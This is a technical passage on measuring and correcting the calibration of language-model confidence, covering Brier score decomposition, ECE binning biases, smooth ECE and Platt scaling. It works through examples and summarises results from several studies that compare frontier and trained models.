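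The Brier score of a constant forecast at the base rate r is r(1 − r), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but only 0.09 at 90%. A raw Brier score is therefore hard to compare across sets of questions. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, use the *skill score*, the fraction by which a Brier score improves on the constant forecast:

skill score = 1 − Brier score / [r(1 − r)]

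In the example, the Brier skill score rises from −0.011 to 0.066. A perfect forecast scores 1, but small positive values can be respectable. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and the news site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the effect of miscalibration on the Brier score from the effect of discrimination. Group the answers by their exact confidence. Let level k have confidence pₖ, accuracy aₖ and a share wₖ of all answers. At this level, a fraction aₖ of the answers cost (1 − pₖ)² and the rest cost pₖ². Expanding the squares gives

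aₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − aₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The first term on the right is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second term remains even if the gap is zero, because some answers at the same confidence level are correct and others are not.

The weighted average of the accuracies aₖ is the base rate r. The average of their squares is r² plus their variance around r, so the average of aₖ(1 − aₖ) is r(1 − r) minus that variance. Adding the squared gaps gives Murphy's decomposition:

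Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = sum of wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)²

resolution = sum of wₖ(aₖ − r)²

uncertainty = r(1 − r)

Despite its name, a lower *reliability term* is better, since it measures miscalibration. The *resolution term* is higher when accuracy differs more between confidence levels, and it lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. In the example:

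reliability = 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0175

resolution = 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.0150

uncertainty = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275

The Brier score is 0.0175 (reliability) − 0.0150 (resolution) + 0.2275 (uncertainty) = 0.2300. The exact fit reduces the reliability term to zero and does not change the other two, so the score falls to 0.2125.

The decomposition can distinguish confidence signals with nearly the same Brier score. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the probe scored 0.16 before correction and the model's stated number scored 0.15, while a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored 0.16. The probe's reliability and resolution terms were both large (0.07 and 0.064) and almost cancelled. For the stated number, both terms were small (0.006 and 0.012). The probe's scores were badly scaled but informative, whereas the stated numbers were close to calibrated but gave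 little information about which answers were correct.

### Exact levels and approximate bins

The decomposition is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence. When confidences vary within a bin, using their mean omits two terms: the variance of confidence within the bin, and minus twice the within-bin covariance between confidence and correctness.

If both levels of the example go into one bin, the bin has a mean confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.65, so its reliability term is 0.0169 and its resolution term is 0. Adding the uncertainty of 0.2275 gives a total of 0.2444 instead of 0.2300. The error of 0.0144 equals twice the within-bin covariance (0.0360) minus the within-bin variance (0.0216).

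Stated confidences often take so few values that no bins are needed. In the data of Alves and Vermeersch, the confidence stated with the answer took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. Token probabilities and probes give almost every answer its own value, so most levels contain one answer and have an accuracy of 0 or 1. The decomposition still holds exactly, but it is useless because the reliability term nearly equals the whole Brier score and the resolution term nearly equals the uncertainty. Gruber and Buettner (2022) point out in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that Murphy considered only forecasts with a finite number of possible values. For continuous scores, researchers have to estimate the terms with bins or smoothing.

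### The counterpart for negative log-likelihood

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives the same three-part split for a wide class of scores that includes NLL. The squared gap between accuracy a and confidence p becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(a, p) = a · ln(a / p) + (1 − a) · ln[(1 − a) / (1 − p)]

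The reliability term is the average of D(aₖ, pₖ), the resolution term is the average of D(aₖ, r), and the uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate, −r · ln(r) − (1 − r) · ln(1 − r). In the example, this gives

NLL = 0.064 − 0.033 + 0.647 = 0.678

The exact fit removes the 0.064 and leaves an NLL of 0.615.

Of the two groups of answers, the one at 0.9 contributes 69% of the ECE, 77% of the Brier reliability term and 87% of the NLL reliability term. The Brier term squares the gaps, which gives more weight to the larger one. The divergence in the NLL term does the same, and it also gives more weight to gaps near 0 or 1.

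### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who thinks an answer has probability q of being correct gets the best expected score by stating q. It is *strictly proper* if every other number gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper because the expected penalty for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only at p = q. NLL is also strictly proper because its expected penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q, p) plus the entropy of q, is lowest only at p = q.

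A score can look reasonable and still fail this test, as the absolute error |p − y| does. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but stating 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.30. A model trained on this score would learn to state probabilities that are too extreme.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. It is not an average of penalties on individual answers either, because each answer's contribution depends on the others in its bin. In the earlier example with ten answers, a forecast that states each group's accuracy and one that states the base rate for every answer both have an ECE of 0, but their Brier scores are 0.20 and 0.24 respectively. Choosing a prompt or a correction method by ECE alone is therefore risky, because ECE does not penalize withholding information.

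### How ECE limits the reliability term

ECE averages absolute gaps and the reliability term averages squared gaps. When both use the same bins,

ECE² ≤ reliability ≤ ECE

The lower limit holds because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The upper limit holds because each gap is between 0 and 1, so squaring can't increase it. In the example, the limits are 0.0169 and 0.13. The reliability term, 0.0175, is close to the lower limit because the gaps, 0.15 and 0.10, are similar in size.

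Three of the signals Alves and Vermeersch tested had the same ECE, 0.07, but different reliability terms: 0.005 for Laya, 0.006 for the stated number and 0.018 for the judging call. If ECE and the reliability term were computed from the same bins, Laya's gaps between confidence and accuracy must all have been close to 0.07, while the judging call must have had at least one gap of about 0.25, because the reliability term can't exceed the largest gap multiplied by the ECE.

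### What an increasing map can change

Suppose a correction turns each distinct confidence into a different new value, as Platt scaling does when its slope is positive. Every level then keeps its size and accuracy. The resolution term depends only on these sizes and accuracies, and the uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Both stay the same, and the whole change in the Brier score comes from the reliability term:

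change in Brier score = change in squared calibration error

Gruber and Buettner prove this for any one-to-one map and extend it to other proper scores, so it also holds for NLL, which has its own reliability term. It holds even when the slope is negative, because the resolution term measures only differences in accuracy between confidence levels, regardless of whether the more confident level is more accurate.

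On Alves and Vermeersch's probe, Platt scaling reduced the reliability term of the Brier score from 0.07 to 0.0001, and the Brier score itself fell by the same 0.07, from 0.16 to 0.09.

Subtracting the Brier score after the map is applied from the score before it therefore measures the improvement in calibration without bins. Gruber and Buettner tested this on image classifiers by measuring the benefit of temperature scaling and two other one-to-one maps on test sets of different sizes. With ECE and most other calibration measures, the apparent benefit depended on the size of the test set, and by some estimates calibration appeared to get worse on small sets. Estimates based on the Brier score were stable. However, the difference in Brier scores does not show how much miscalibration remains.

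The result does not hold in two cases. First, isotonic regression can merge levels, which lowers the resolution term if their accuracies differ. If it merged both levels of the example into 0.65, the reliability term would be 0, but the Brier score would be 0.2275 instead of 0.2125. Second, computing the resolution term from bins can lower it even when the map keeps the levels distinct. If a map turns 0.9 into 0.68 and 0.6 into 0.62, both levels land in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, and the binned resolution falls from 0.015 to 0.

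### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose 92 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.82 are correct, and 78 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.88 are correct. A bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, so ECE is 0 even though confidence is off by 0.10 in both groups. With bins half as wide, ECE is 0.10.

The placement of bin edges matters as well, especially for stated confidences, because round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9 fall exactly on the edges of ten equal-width bins. Take three groups of 100 answers:

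| Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 |

If the software puts 0.90 in the lower bin, the first two groups cancel and ECE is 0.033. If it puts 0.90 in the upper bin, ECE is 0.067.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can never make the true calibration error look larger when there is unlimited data. They also show that for any choice of bins, there is a distribution of answers for which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. (Their calibration error is the square root of the reliability term.)

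They then tested for the effect on an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They fitted Platt scaling on 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to choose bins with equal numbers of images, and measured the calibration error on another 25,000. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but was at least twice as high with finer bins.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that methods like Platt scaling are less calibrated than researchers had reported. Their conclusion applies when the corrected confidences can take a continuous range of values, as they can when the confidence comes from token probabilities or a probe. When a model gives only a few different confidence values, Platt scaling also produces only a few, and each can have its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, recommend using one bin per value for any forecaster with a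 small set of outputs, such as the Finnish weather service, which gave rain forecasts in multiples of 10%.

For continuous scores, Kumar and colleagues propose fitting a Platt curve, dividing its outputs into bins with equal numbers of answers, and replacing each output with its bin's average. The outputs then take few enough values for their calibration error to be measured. Answers in the same bin get the same score, which loses some resolution, but Kumar and colleagues prove that the loss is small with many bins.

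### The noise floor

Finer bins reduce cancellation, but they also contain fewer answers, which pushes ECE up. For example, a perfectly calibrated model with 500 answers in ten bins of 50, and an accuracy of about 70% in each bin, has an expected ECE of about 0.05, although its true calibration error is zero. By chance, the accuracy in a bin of 50 varies with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 0.065. ECE uses absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. For a normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations, which gives 0.80 × 0.065 ≈ 0.05.

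With all 500 answers in one bin, the standard deviation is about 0.020 and the expected ECE is about 0.016. In general, for B bins of equal size and accuracy a,

expected ECE of a calibrated model ≈ 0.80 · √[a(1 − a) · B / n]

Halving this floor takes four times as many answers. The floor also means that ECE can penalise a calibrated forecaster for using varied confidences. On 500 answers, a forecaster who spreads calibrated confidences over ten bins should expect an ECE near 0.05, while one who always states the base rate should expect about 0.016.

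In Shen's table, Platt scaling left Qwen2.5-3B with an ECE of 0.015 on 1,271 ARC questions, at 75% accuracy. By the formula, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.010 if its confidences all fell in one bin, and up to 0.017 if they were spread over three. An ECE of 0.015 is therefore little evidence that any miscalibration remained.

The binned reliability term is also biased upward. Its expected value for a calibrated model is about B · a(1 − a) / n, or 0.0042 with ten bins in the example above. Chance differences between bins inflate the resolution term by nearly as much, so the two errors almost cancel in the decomposition. The Brier score itself is computed without bins and does not have this bias.

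In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) used simulation to measure the bias of binned ECE estimates. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers and computed the true calibration error of each curve. They then drew artificial data sets from the curves and compared the binned estimates with the true values. The upward bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models. Noise therefore inflates ECE more after successful Platt scaling than before it, so a small evaluation split will tend to understate the improvement.

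In a test that allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, a binned measure computed from fewer than 500 answers reliably detected miscalibration only when it exceeded 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. Many evaluations of language-model confidence use only a few hundred answers, which is enough to show gross overconfidence but too few to show that a model is well calibrated.

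### Better binned estimates

The simplest improvement is to use *equal-mass* bins, which each hold the same number of answers, instead of bins of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced the bias of every binned measure they tested. Model confidences tend to cluster near 1, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. Equal-mass bins work less well for stated confidences, because there is no sensible way to divide 300 answers that all have a confidence of 0.95.

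Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues analyse a *debiased* estimator from meteorology, which replaces the squared gap in each bin with

(confₖ − accₖ)² − accₖ(1 − accₖ) / (nₖ − 1)

For example, if a bin of 50 answers has a confidence of 0.70 and 38 are correct, its accuracy is 0.76. Subtracting the correction of 0.0037 from the squared gap of 0.0036 gives about −0.0001, so the gap is no larger than chance would produce. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins under this estimator, and in direct proportion to the number of bins under the ordinary one. This estimator measures the reliability term, not ECE. They offer a separate correction for ECE, but without a proof.

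Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their *sweep* method starts with two equal-mass bins and increases the number until a higher-confidence bin has lower accuracy than the one below it, then uses the previous number. This assumes that true accuracy rises with confidence, which is plausible for most signals but doubtful when AUROC is close to 0.5.

The choice of ECE estimator can change which recalibration method looks best. For the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, which assigns each bin its observed accuracy, with temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Selecting by ordinary ECE gave the method with the lowest estimated true error for three classifiers, and selecting by the sweep estimator did so for seven. The sweep estimator did better on realistic, miscalibrated models, while the debiased estimator had less bias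 when calibration was perfect. The debiased estimator is therefore probably the better choice after Platt scaling.

### Smoothing instead of bins

Kernel smoothing replaces bins with weighted averages. Błasiok and Nakkiran's *smooth ECE* starts from the residual y − p of each answer. At every point t between 0 and 1, it adds up the residuals of all answers, with weights that follow a bell curve and shrink as p gets further from t. The measure is the total absolute size of the result:

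smooth ECE at width σ = ∫ |mean of K(t, pᵢ) · (yᵢ − pᵢ)| dt

Here K is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that range. A wider curve lets more errors of opposite sign cancel, so the measure falls or stays the same as σ grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the one width at which the measure equals σ, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a setting. A program can find this width quickly by binary search.

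The main benefit of smooth ECE is that small changes in confidence have only small effects on it. Suppose every answer has a confidence of 0.5 and half are correct, so ECE is 0. Then the correct answers move to 0.501 and the incorrect ones to 0.499. If 0.5 is a bin edge, one bin is now entirely correct and the other entirely incorrect, so ECE jumps to 0.499. Smooth ECE rises to only about 0.02. The *distance to calibration* is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the forecasts calibrated, which is at most 0.001 in this example. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE always lies between half this distance and twice its square root.

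Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used smooth calibration error alongside the Brier score and AUROC. The models they tested read experimental results and stated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, with half of the hypotheses true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, mainly because of poor calibration. The researchers then trained an open model on proper scores. A version with a numerical output had the best Brier score (0.177) and AUROC (0.820), with a smooth calibration error of 0.066. Versions that wrote their probabilities as text had a lower calibration error, 0.032, but worse Brier scores, so ranking by calibration error alone would have put the more informative numerical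 version last.

Smooth ECE is still positive for a calibrated model when the sample is small, because it adds up absolute values. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses the same name for a different measure, which smooths the labels instead of the residuals and uses a fixed width of 0.01. A smoothed plot of accuracy against confidence also doesn't show resolution, and *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that this made it hard to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression.

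In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) measure calibration without bins or smoothing. They sort the answers by confidence and plot the running total of y − p, divided by the number of answers. The line is nearly flat where confidence is calibrated, and its slope elsewhere gives the size of the error. The summary measure is how far the line moves from zero. For the 200 answers at 0.82 and 0.88, the line rises to 0.05 and returns to zero, showing the opposite errors that cancel out in a single bin.

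It is unclear how often the flaws of binned ECE change a conclusion. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, 2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. They may differ more on confidences stated by language models, which are often round numbers that fall on bin edges.

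## Gains when stated confidence is far from accuracy

Platt scaling improves the Brier score only through the reliability term, so it helps most when a model's stated confidence is far from its accuracy. A high ECE guarantees large room for improvement because the reliability term is at least ECE². With an ECE of 0.30, the term is at least 0.09, which is large given that always stating the base rate gives a Brier score of at most 0.25.

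Suppose a model gives probabilities for 2,000 claims, half of which are true. It gives 1,000 of them a probability of 0.10, and 35% of these are true. It gives the other 1,000 a probability of 0.30, and 65% of these are true. The probabilities are much too low, but they rank the two groups correctly.

reliability = 0.5 × 0.25² + 0.5 × 0.35² = 0.0925

resolution = 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.0225

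Brier score = 0.0925 − 0.0225 + 0.25 = 0.3200

Platt scaling with a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of 1.40 raises a confidence of 0.10 to 0.35 and one of 0.30 to 0.65. ECE falls from 0.30 to 0, and the Brier score falls by the whole reliability term to 0.2275. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the intercept, since the slope is close to 1.

Always stating the base rate of 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the original probabilities do worse than the base rate and the corrected ones do better. In general, forecasts do worse than the base rate when their reliability term is larger than their resolution term. A perfect correction removes the reliability term, and the forecasts then beat the base rate by the resolution term.

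The Brier score can fall a long way even when confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In Shen's tests, Gemma3-1B had an AUROC of 0.516 on school science questions. Its raw ECE of 0.687 implies a Brier reliability term of at least 0.47, which puts its Brier score at about 0.66 or higher. After Platt scaling, the score was probably close to 0.19. But giving every answer a confidence of 25.5%, the model's accuracy, would also score 0.19, so the corrected confidences were hardly more useful than a constant.

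### Seven systems judging scientific evidence

In October 2026, Igoe and colleagues reported how Platt scaling affected seven systems that forecast whether biological hypotheses were true. Each test episode contains a hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments, but not the result that settles the question. In one episode, the hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene in a stomach cancer cell line. The evidence includes one experiment in which the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and another in which the drug raised it in skin cancer cells.

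The test set has 2,000 episodes in each of three domains: the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Half of the hypotheses in each domain are true.

Four of the systems had no training on the task: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without written reasoning. The other three, called Ibis0, are versions of Qwen3 trained on 32,000 episodes per domain. Two of these write a probability as text, one after reasoning, and the third is a classifier that outputs a number directly.

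For each system and domain, the researchers fitted a slope and an intercept on a random half of the episodes and applied them to the other half. They then swapped the halves, so they never scored an episode with parameters fitted on it. The table gives averages over the three domains.

| System | Brier score, before → after | Smooth calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
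| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 → 0.232 | 0.310 → 0.060 | 0.661 → 0.658 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 → 0.215 | 0.270 → 0.028 | 0.704 → 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 → 0.206 | 0.260 → 0.024 | 0.737 → 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 → 0.200 | 0.239 → 0.031 | 0.752 → 0.751 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 → 0.192 | 0.032 → 0.017 | 0.773 → 0.772 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 → 0.206 | 0.033 → 0.026 | 0.733 → 0.733 |
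| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 → 0.171 | 0.066 → 0.021 | 0.820 → 0.819 |

Platt scaling cut GPT-5.6-sol's reliability term from 0.083 to 0.001 and its Brier score by the same 0.082. For Claude Opus 5, both fell by about 0.077. Before scaling, both models did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The 95% intervals for their Brier scores started at 0.279 and 0.269, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. After scaling, both did clearly better than the constant forecast, with skill scores rising from −0.15 to 0.18 for GPT-5.6-sol and from −0.11 to 0.20 for Claude Opus 5.

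AUROC changed by at most 0.003, and only because the two halves of each domain had slightly different maps, which could reverse the order of two episodes from different halves.

Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of the three Ibis0 systems by only 0.001 to 0.007. It had little miscalibration to correct, because training that rewarded accurate probabilities had already left their reliability terms between 0.002 and 0.008.

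### Why the frontier models had so much to gain

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 gave probabilities that were too low, as in the example with 0.10 and 0.30. Sánchez found the opposite, overconfidence, when GPT-5.6-sol answered questions about documents.

The base rate may explain part of the difference. Igoe and colleagues balanced the hypotheses so that half were true, although the original data sets were unbalanced, and did not mention this in their standard prompts. A model with a low prior for such hypotheses would give low probabilities. When they told the models to start from a prior of 0.5, calibration improved modestly but discrimination got worse. Platt scaling adjusts for the base rate through its intercept without worsening discrimination, so some of the improvement may come from learning how the benchmark was balanced.

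The gains also varied a lot between domains:

| Domain | GPT-5.6-sol, Brier before → after | Claude Opus 5, Brier before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 0.339 → 0.219 | 0.338 → 0.223 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.268 → 0.180 | 0.292 → 0.179 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.257 → 0.217 | 0.202 → 0.197 |

Claude Opus 5 gained about 0.114 in each of the first two domains but only 0.005 in the third, where its smooth calibration error was already 0.079. A single map for all three domains would probably have helped it less, since two needed a large upward correction and the third needed almost none. Even with a separate map, smooth calibration error in the third domain was still 0.053, so a logistic curve may not describe the miscalibration there very well.

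### Why every system needs the same treatment

If the researchers had recalibrated only the models with no training on the task, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 would have had smooth calibration errors of 0.024 and 0.031, compared with 0.032, 0.033 and 0.066 for the three Ibis0 systems. The frontier models would have looked better calibrated than systems trained specifically for calibration, but only because they alone had been corrected using labelled data from the test domain.

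After all seven systems are recalibrated, Ibis0 without reasoning ranks first at 0.017, the Ibis0 classifier second at 0.021 and GPT-5.6-sol third at 0.024. The classifier gains the most of the three trained systems because it was the worst calibrated of them before scaling. The 95% intervals of the top three overlap, so it is unclear which is best calibrated after scaling.

Scaling both models also better shows how much the training improved discrimination. Before scaling, the Ibis0 classifier's Brier score was 0.100 lower than that of Claude Opus 5. After scaling, the difference was 0.029, so about 70% of the original advantage came from better-scaled probabilities. The remaining advantage is larger than chance would explain. Some test results had appeared as evidence in training episodes, but this leakage is unlikely to explain the advantage either, because removing the affected test episodes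 changed the Ibis0 systems' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

After recalibration, ranking the seven systems by Brier score gives the same order as ranking them by AUROC. The two rankings differed before recalibration, when Claude Opus 5 had a higher AUROC than Ibis0 with reasoning but a Brier score that was 0.070 worse.

Raw scores are still the right comparison for someone who has no labelled outcomes and must use the probabilities as they are, while someone who can fit a recalibration map should compare the recalibrated scores. A table that mixes the two is misleading for both, because some systems' scores include a correction that the others could also have received.

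Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling to all eight confidence signals they tested on a small model's answers. Before scaling, token probabilities and Laya had the best Brier scores, at 0.13. After scaling, the hidden-state probe scored better than both, at 0.09, while token probabilities improved to 0.10 and Laya stayed at 0.13.

Three further classifiers, which predicted correctness from the text of the question, context and answer, improved from 0.18–0.19 to 0.10. Before scaling, they did worse than the base rate, with ECEs of 0.23 to 0.30, although they discriminated as well as token probabilities did. Their training, like the probe's, gave correct answers less weight. This lowered the predicted probabilities, and Platt scaling could largely undo this shift.

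### From hypotheses to answers

The forecasts in the study by Igoe and colleagues are probabilities that a given hypothesis is true, which limits how far the results apply to a model's confidence in answers it wrote itself. All seven systems judged the same hypotheses, so they shared the same labels and base rate. When models write their own answers, their accuracies differ, and therefore so do their base rates, and a grader has to decide which answers are correct. Models may also be worse at spotting errors in their own answers than at weighing evidence for someone else's hypothesis.

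The relationship between the reliability term and the Brier score is the same in both settings, because it follows from the definitions. The AUROC and the size and direction of the miscalibration may be quite different between them.

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, provide a test on answer confidence proper. Pinocchio is a separate model that reads a question and another model's answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and compared it with the models' own stated confidence on 1,953 held-out answers:

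| Confidence signal | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.326 | 0.299 | 0.610 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.232 | 0.034 | 0.610 |
| Pinocchio, not rescaled | 0.164 | 0.107 | 0.863 |

The raw Brier score of 0.326 is worse than 0.25, the worst score a base-rate forecast can get. Platt scaling lowered it by 0.094, close to 0.089, the smallest reliability term possible with an ECE of 0.299. The improvement is about as large as in the hypothesis study, but the corrected confidences are less informative. An estimate based only on answer length scored 0.237, nearly as good as the 0.232 for corrected stated confidence.

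These questions probably make overconfidence look worse than it is in ordinary use. Hayes and colleagues chose mainly benchmarks on which strong models answer between 20% and 80% of questions correctly, because they needed enough wrong answers to train on. A model that always states high confidence has a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on such questions than on easy ones.

Their table also shows the problem with rescaling some methods but not others. The rescaled stated confidence has a lower ECE than Pinocchio, although Pinocchio has a much lower Brier score and separates correct from incorrect answers far better. Rescaling Pinocchio would probably reduce its ECE too. When the researchers used Pinocchio on four open models that were not in its training data, Platt scaling with 100 labelled answers per model cut its ECE from 0.21–0.30 to 0.07–0.08.

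Platt scaling can leave about half of the miscalibration in place. Hao and colleagues applied it to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, using the average of the model's raw token scores as input instead of the logit of a probability. ECE on held-out questions fell only from 0.183 to 0.090. It was almost the same after scaling on the questions used for fitting, at 0.091, so overfitting can't explain the remaining error. This suggests that a logistic curve was the wrong shape for these scores.

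How much a recent model stands to gain depends heavily on the model. The results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues on multiple-choice questions, all without rescaling, give a rough idea of the range:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Base-rate Brier score | ECE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
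| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.005 |

The last column shows roughly the minimum amount by which a perfect correction would lower the Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score would fall by at least 0.118, enough to bring it roughly level with always predicting the base rate. Claude Opus 4.6's score may fall by as little as 0.005, and its raw confidences already score comfortably better than the base rate.

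Platt scaling gave only a small gain in Brier score in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) because the initial calibration error was small. The paper scored answers by the share of their checkable claims that passed verification. On 484 held-out items, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of this score from 0.111 to 0.060, but the Brier score fell only from 0.121 to 0.111. An ECE of 0.111 implies that the reliability term of the Brier score was at least 0.012, so a gain of 0.010 is about what one would expect if the gaps between confidence and accuracy were fairly even across bins.

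## When ECE falls but the Brier score does not

Platt scaling can cut ECE sharply while barely changing the Brier score. The original calibration errors may have been too small to have much effect on a squared score. The confidences may contain no information about which answers are correct, so Platt scaling can only replace them with the base rate. Or scaling may improve the confidences for most answers but make a few much worse. ECE falls in all three cases, so other measures are needed to tell them apart.

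### Small errors

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.78 for every answer and 70% of its answers are correct. ECE is 0.08, and the Brier score is 0.08² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0064 + 0.21 = 0.2164. Lowering every confidence to 0.70 reduces ECE to 0 but reduces the Brier score by only 3%, to 0.21.

A uniform gap between confidence and accuracy adds its square to the Brier score, so small gaps add very little. A gap of 0.20 adds 0.04, while a gap of 0.05 adds only 0.0025. If a paper rounds Brier scores to two decimals, correcting a uniform gap of less than about 0.07 may not change the reported score.

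Platt scaling lowers the Brier score by the same amount when the confidences vary and are informative. Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.98 for half of its answers, of which 90% are correct, and 0.58 for the other half, of which 50% are correct. Confidence again exceeds accuracy by 0.08 in both halves, and Platt scaling again lowers the Brier score by 0.0064, from 0.1764 to 0.1700.

A reduction this small in the Brier score is hard to detect. When 0.70 replaces 0.78 in the first example, the squared error rises by 0.0416 on each correct answer and falls by 0.1184 on each incorrect one. The standard deviation of these changes is 0.16 × √0.21, or about 0.073. With 200 answers, the standard error of the average change is 0.0052, so the reduction of 0.0064 is only about 1.2 standard errors. Reaching two standard errors would take about 525 answers. Comparing separate error bars on the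 two Brier scores makes the reduction even harder to detect, because the score before correction alone has a standard error of 0.018.

A gap between mean confidence and accuracy is easier to detect directly than through the Brier score. Accuracy on 200 answers has a standard error of 0.032, so a gap of 0.08 is about 2.5 standard errors. A Brier score that barely changes after Platt scaling is therefore weak evidence that the original confidences were well calibrated.

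### Confidence with no signal

Suppose a model states 0.95 for half of its answers and 0.85 for the other half, and 40% are correct in both halves. ECE is 0.50. The Brier score is

0.5 × 0.55² + 0.5 × 0.45² + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.2525 + 0.24 = 0.4925

If correct and incorrect answers have the same average logit, as they do here, giving every answer the base rate meets both fitting conditions for Platt scaling. The fitted slope is therefore zero, and every answer's confidence collapses to the base rate, r = 0.40. ECE falls to 0, but the Brier score is r(1 − r) = 0.24.

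The Brier score has halved, but giving every answer a confidence of 40%, the model's overall accuracy, would produce the same score. The skill score, which measures improvement over that constant forecast, therefore rises from −1.05 to 0. In Shen's results, Gemma3-1B came close to this pattern on school science questions.

On new answers, the skill score after a collapse is usually slightly below zero. If researchers estimate the base rate on 200 answers and score it on 200 others, the expected skill is about −0.01 because the two sets' base rates differ by chance. Random error in the slope lowers it a little more.

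When the base rate is very high or very low, a forecaster with no skill can get a good Brier score as well as a low ECE. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, give the example of a city like Los Angeles with ten rainy days a year. A forecaster who gives a 2.7% chance of rain every day has an ECE of zero. The Brier score is 0.027, which would be outstanding for predicting a coin flip, but the skill score is zero.

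### The most skill that rescaling can reach

Putting Murphy's decomposition into the definition of the skill score gives

skill score = (resolution − reliability) / [r(1 − r)]

Platt scaling with a positive slope changes only the reliability term of the Brier score, so the highest Brier skill score it can reach on a set of answers is resolution / [r(1 − r)], where r is the fraction of answers that are correct.

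In the example with confidences of 0.98 and 0.58, the accuracies of 0.90 and 0.50 give a resolution of 0.04, so the limit on the skill score is 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19. The score was already 0.16 before correction. In the example with no signal, the resolution and the limit are both zero. Researchers can estimate this limit before fitting anything and use it to judge whether rescaling is worthwhile or they need a different confidence signal.

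### A few large errors in place of many small ones

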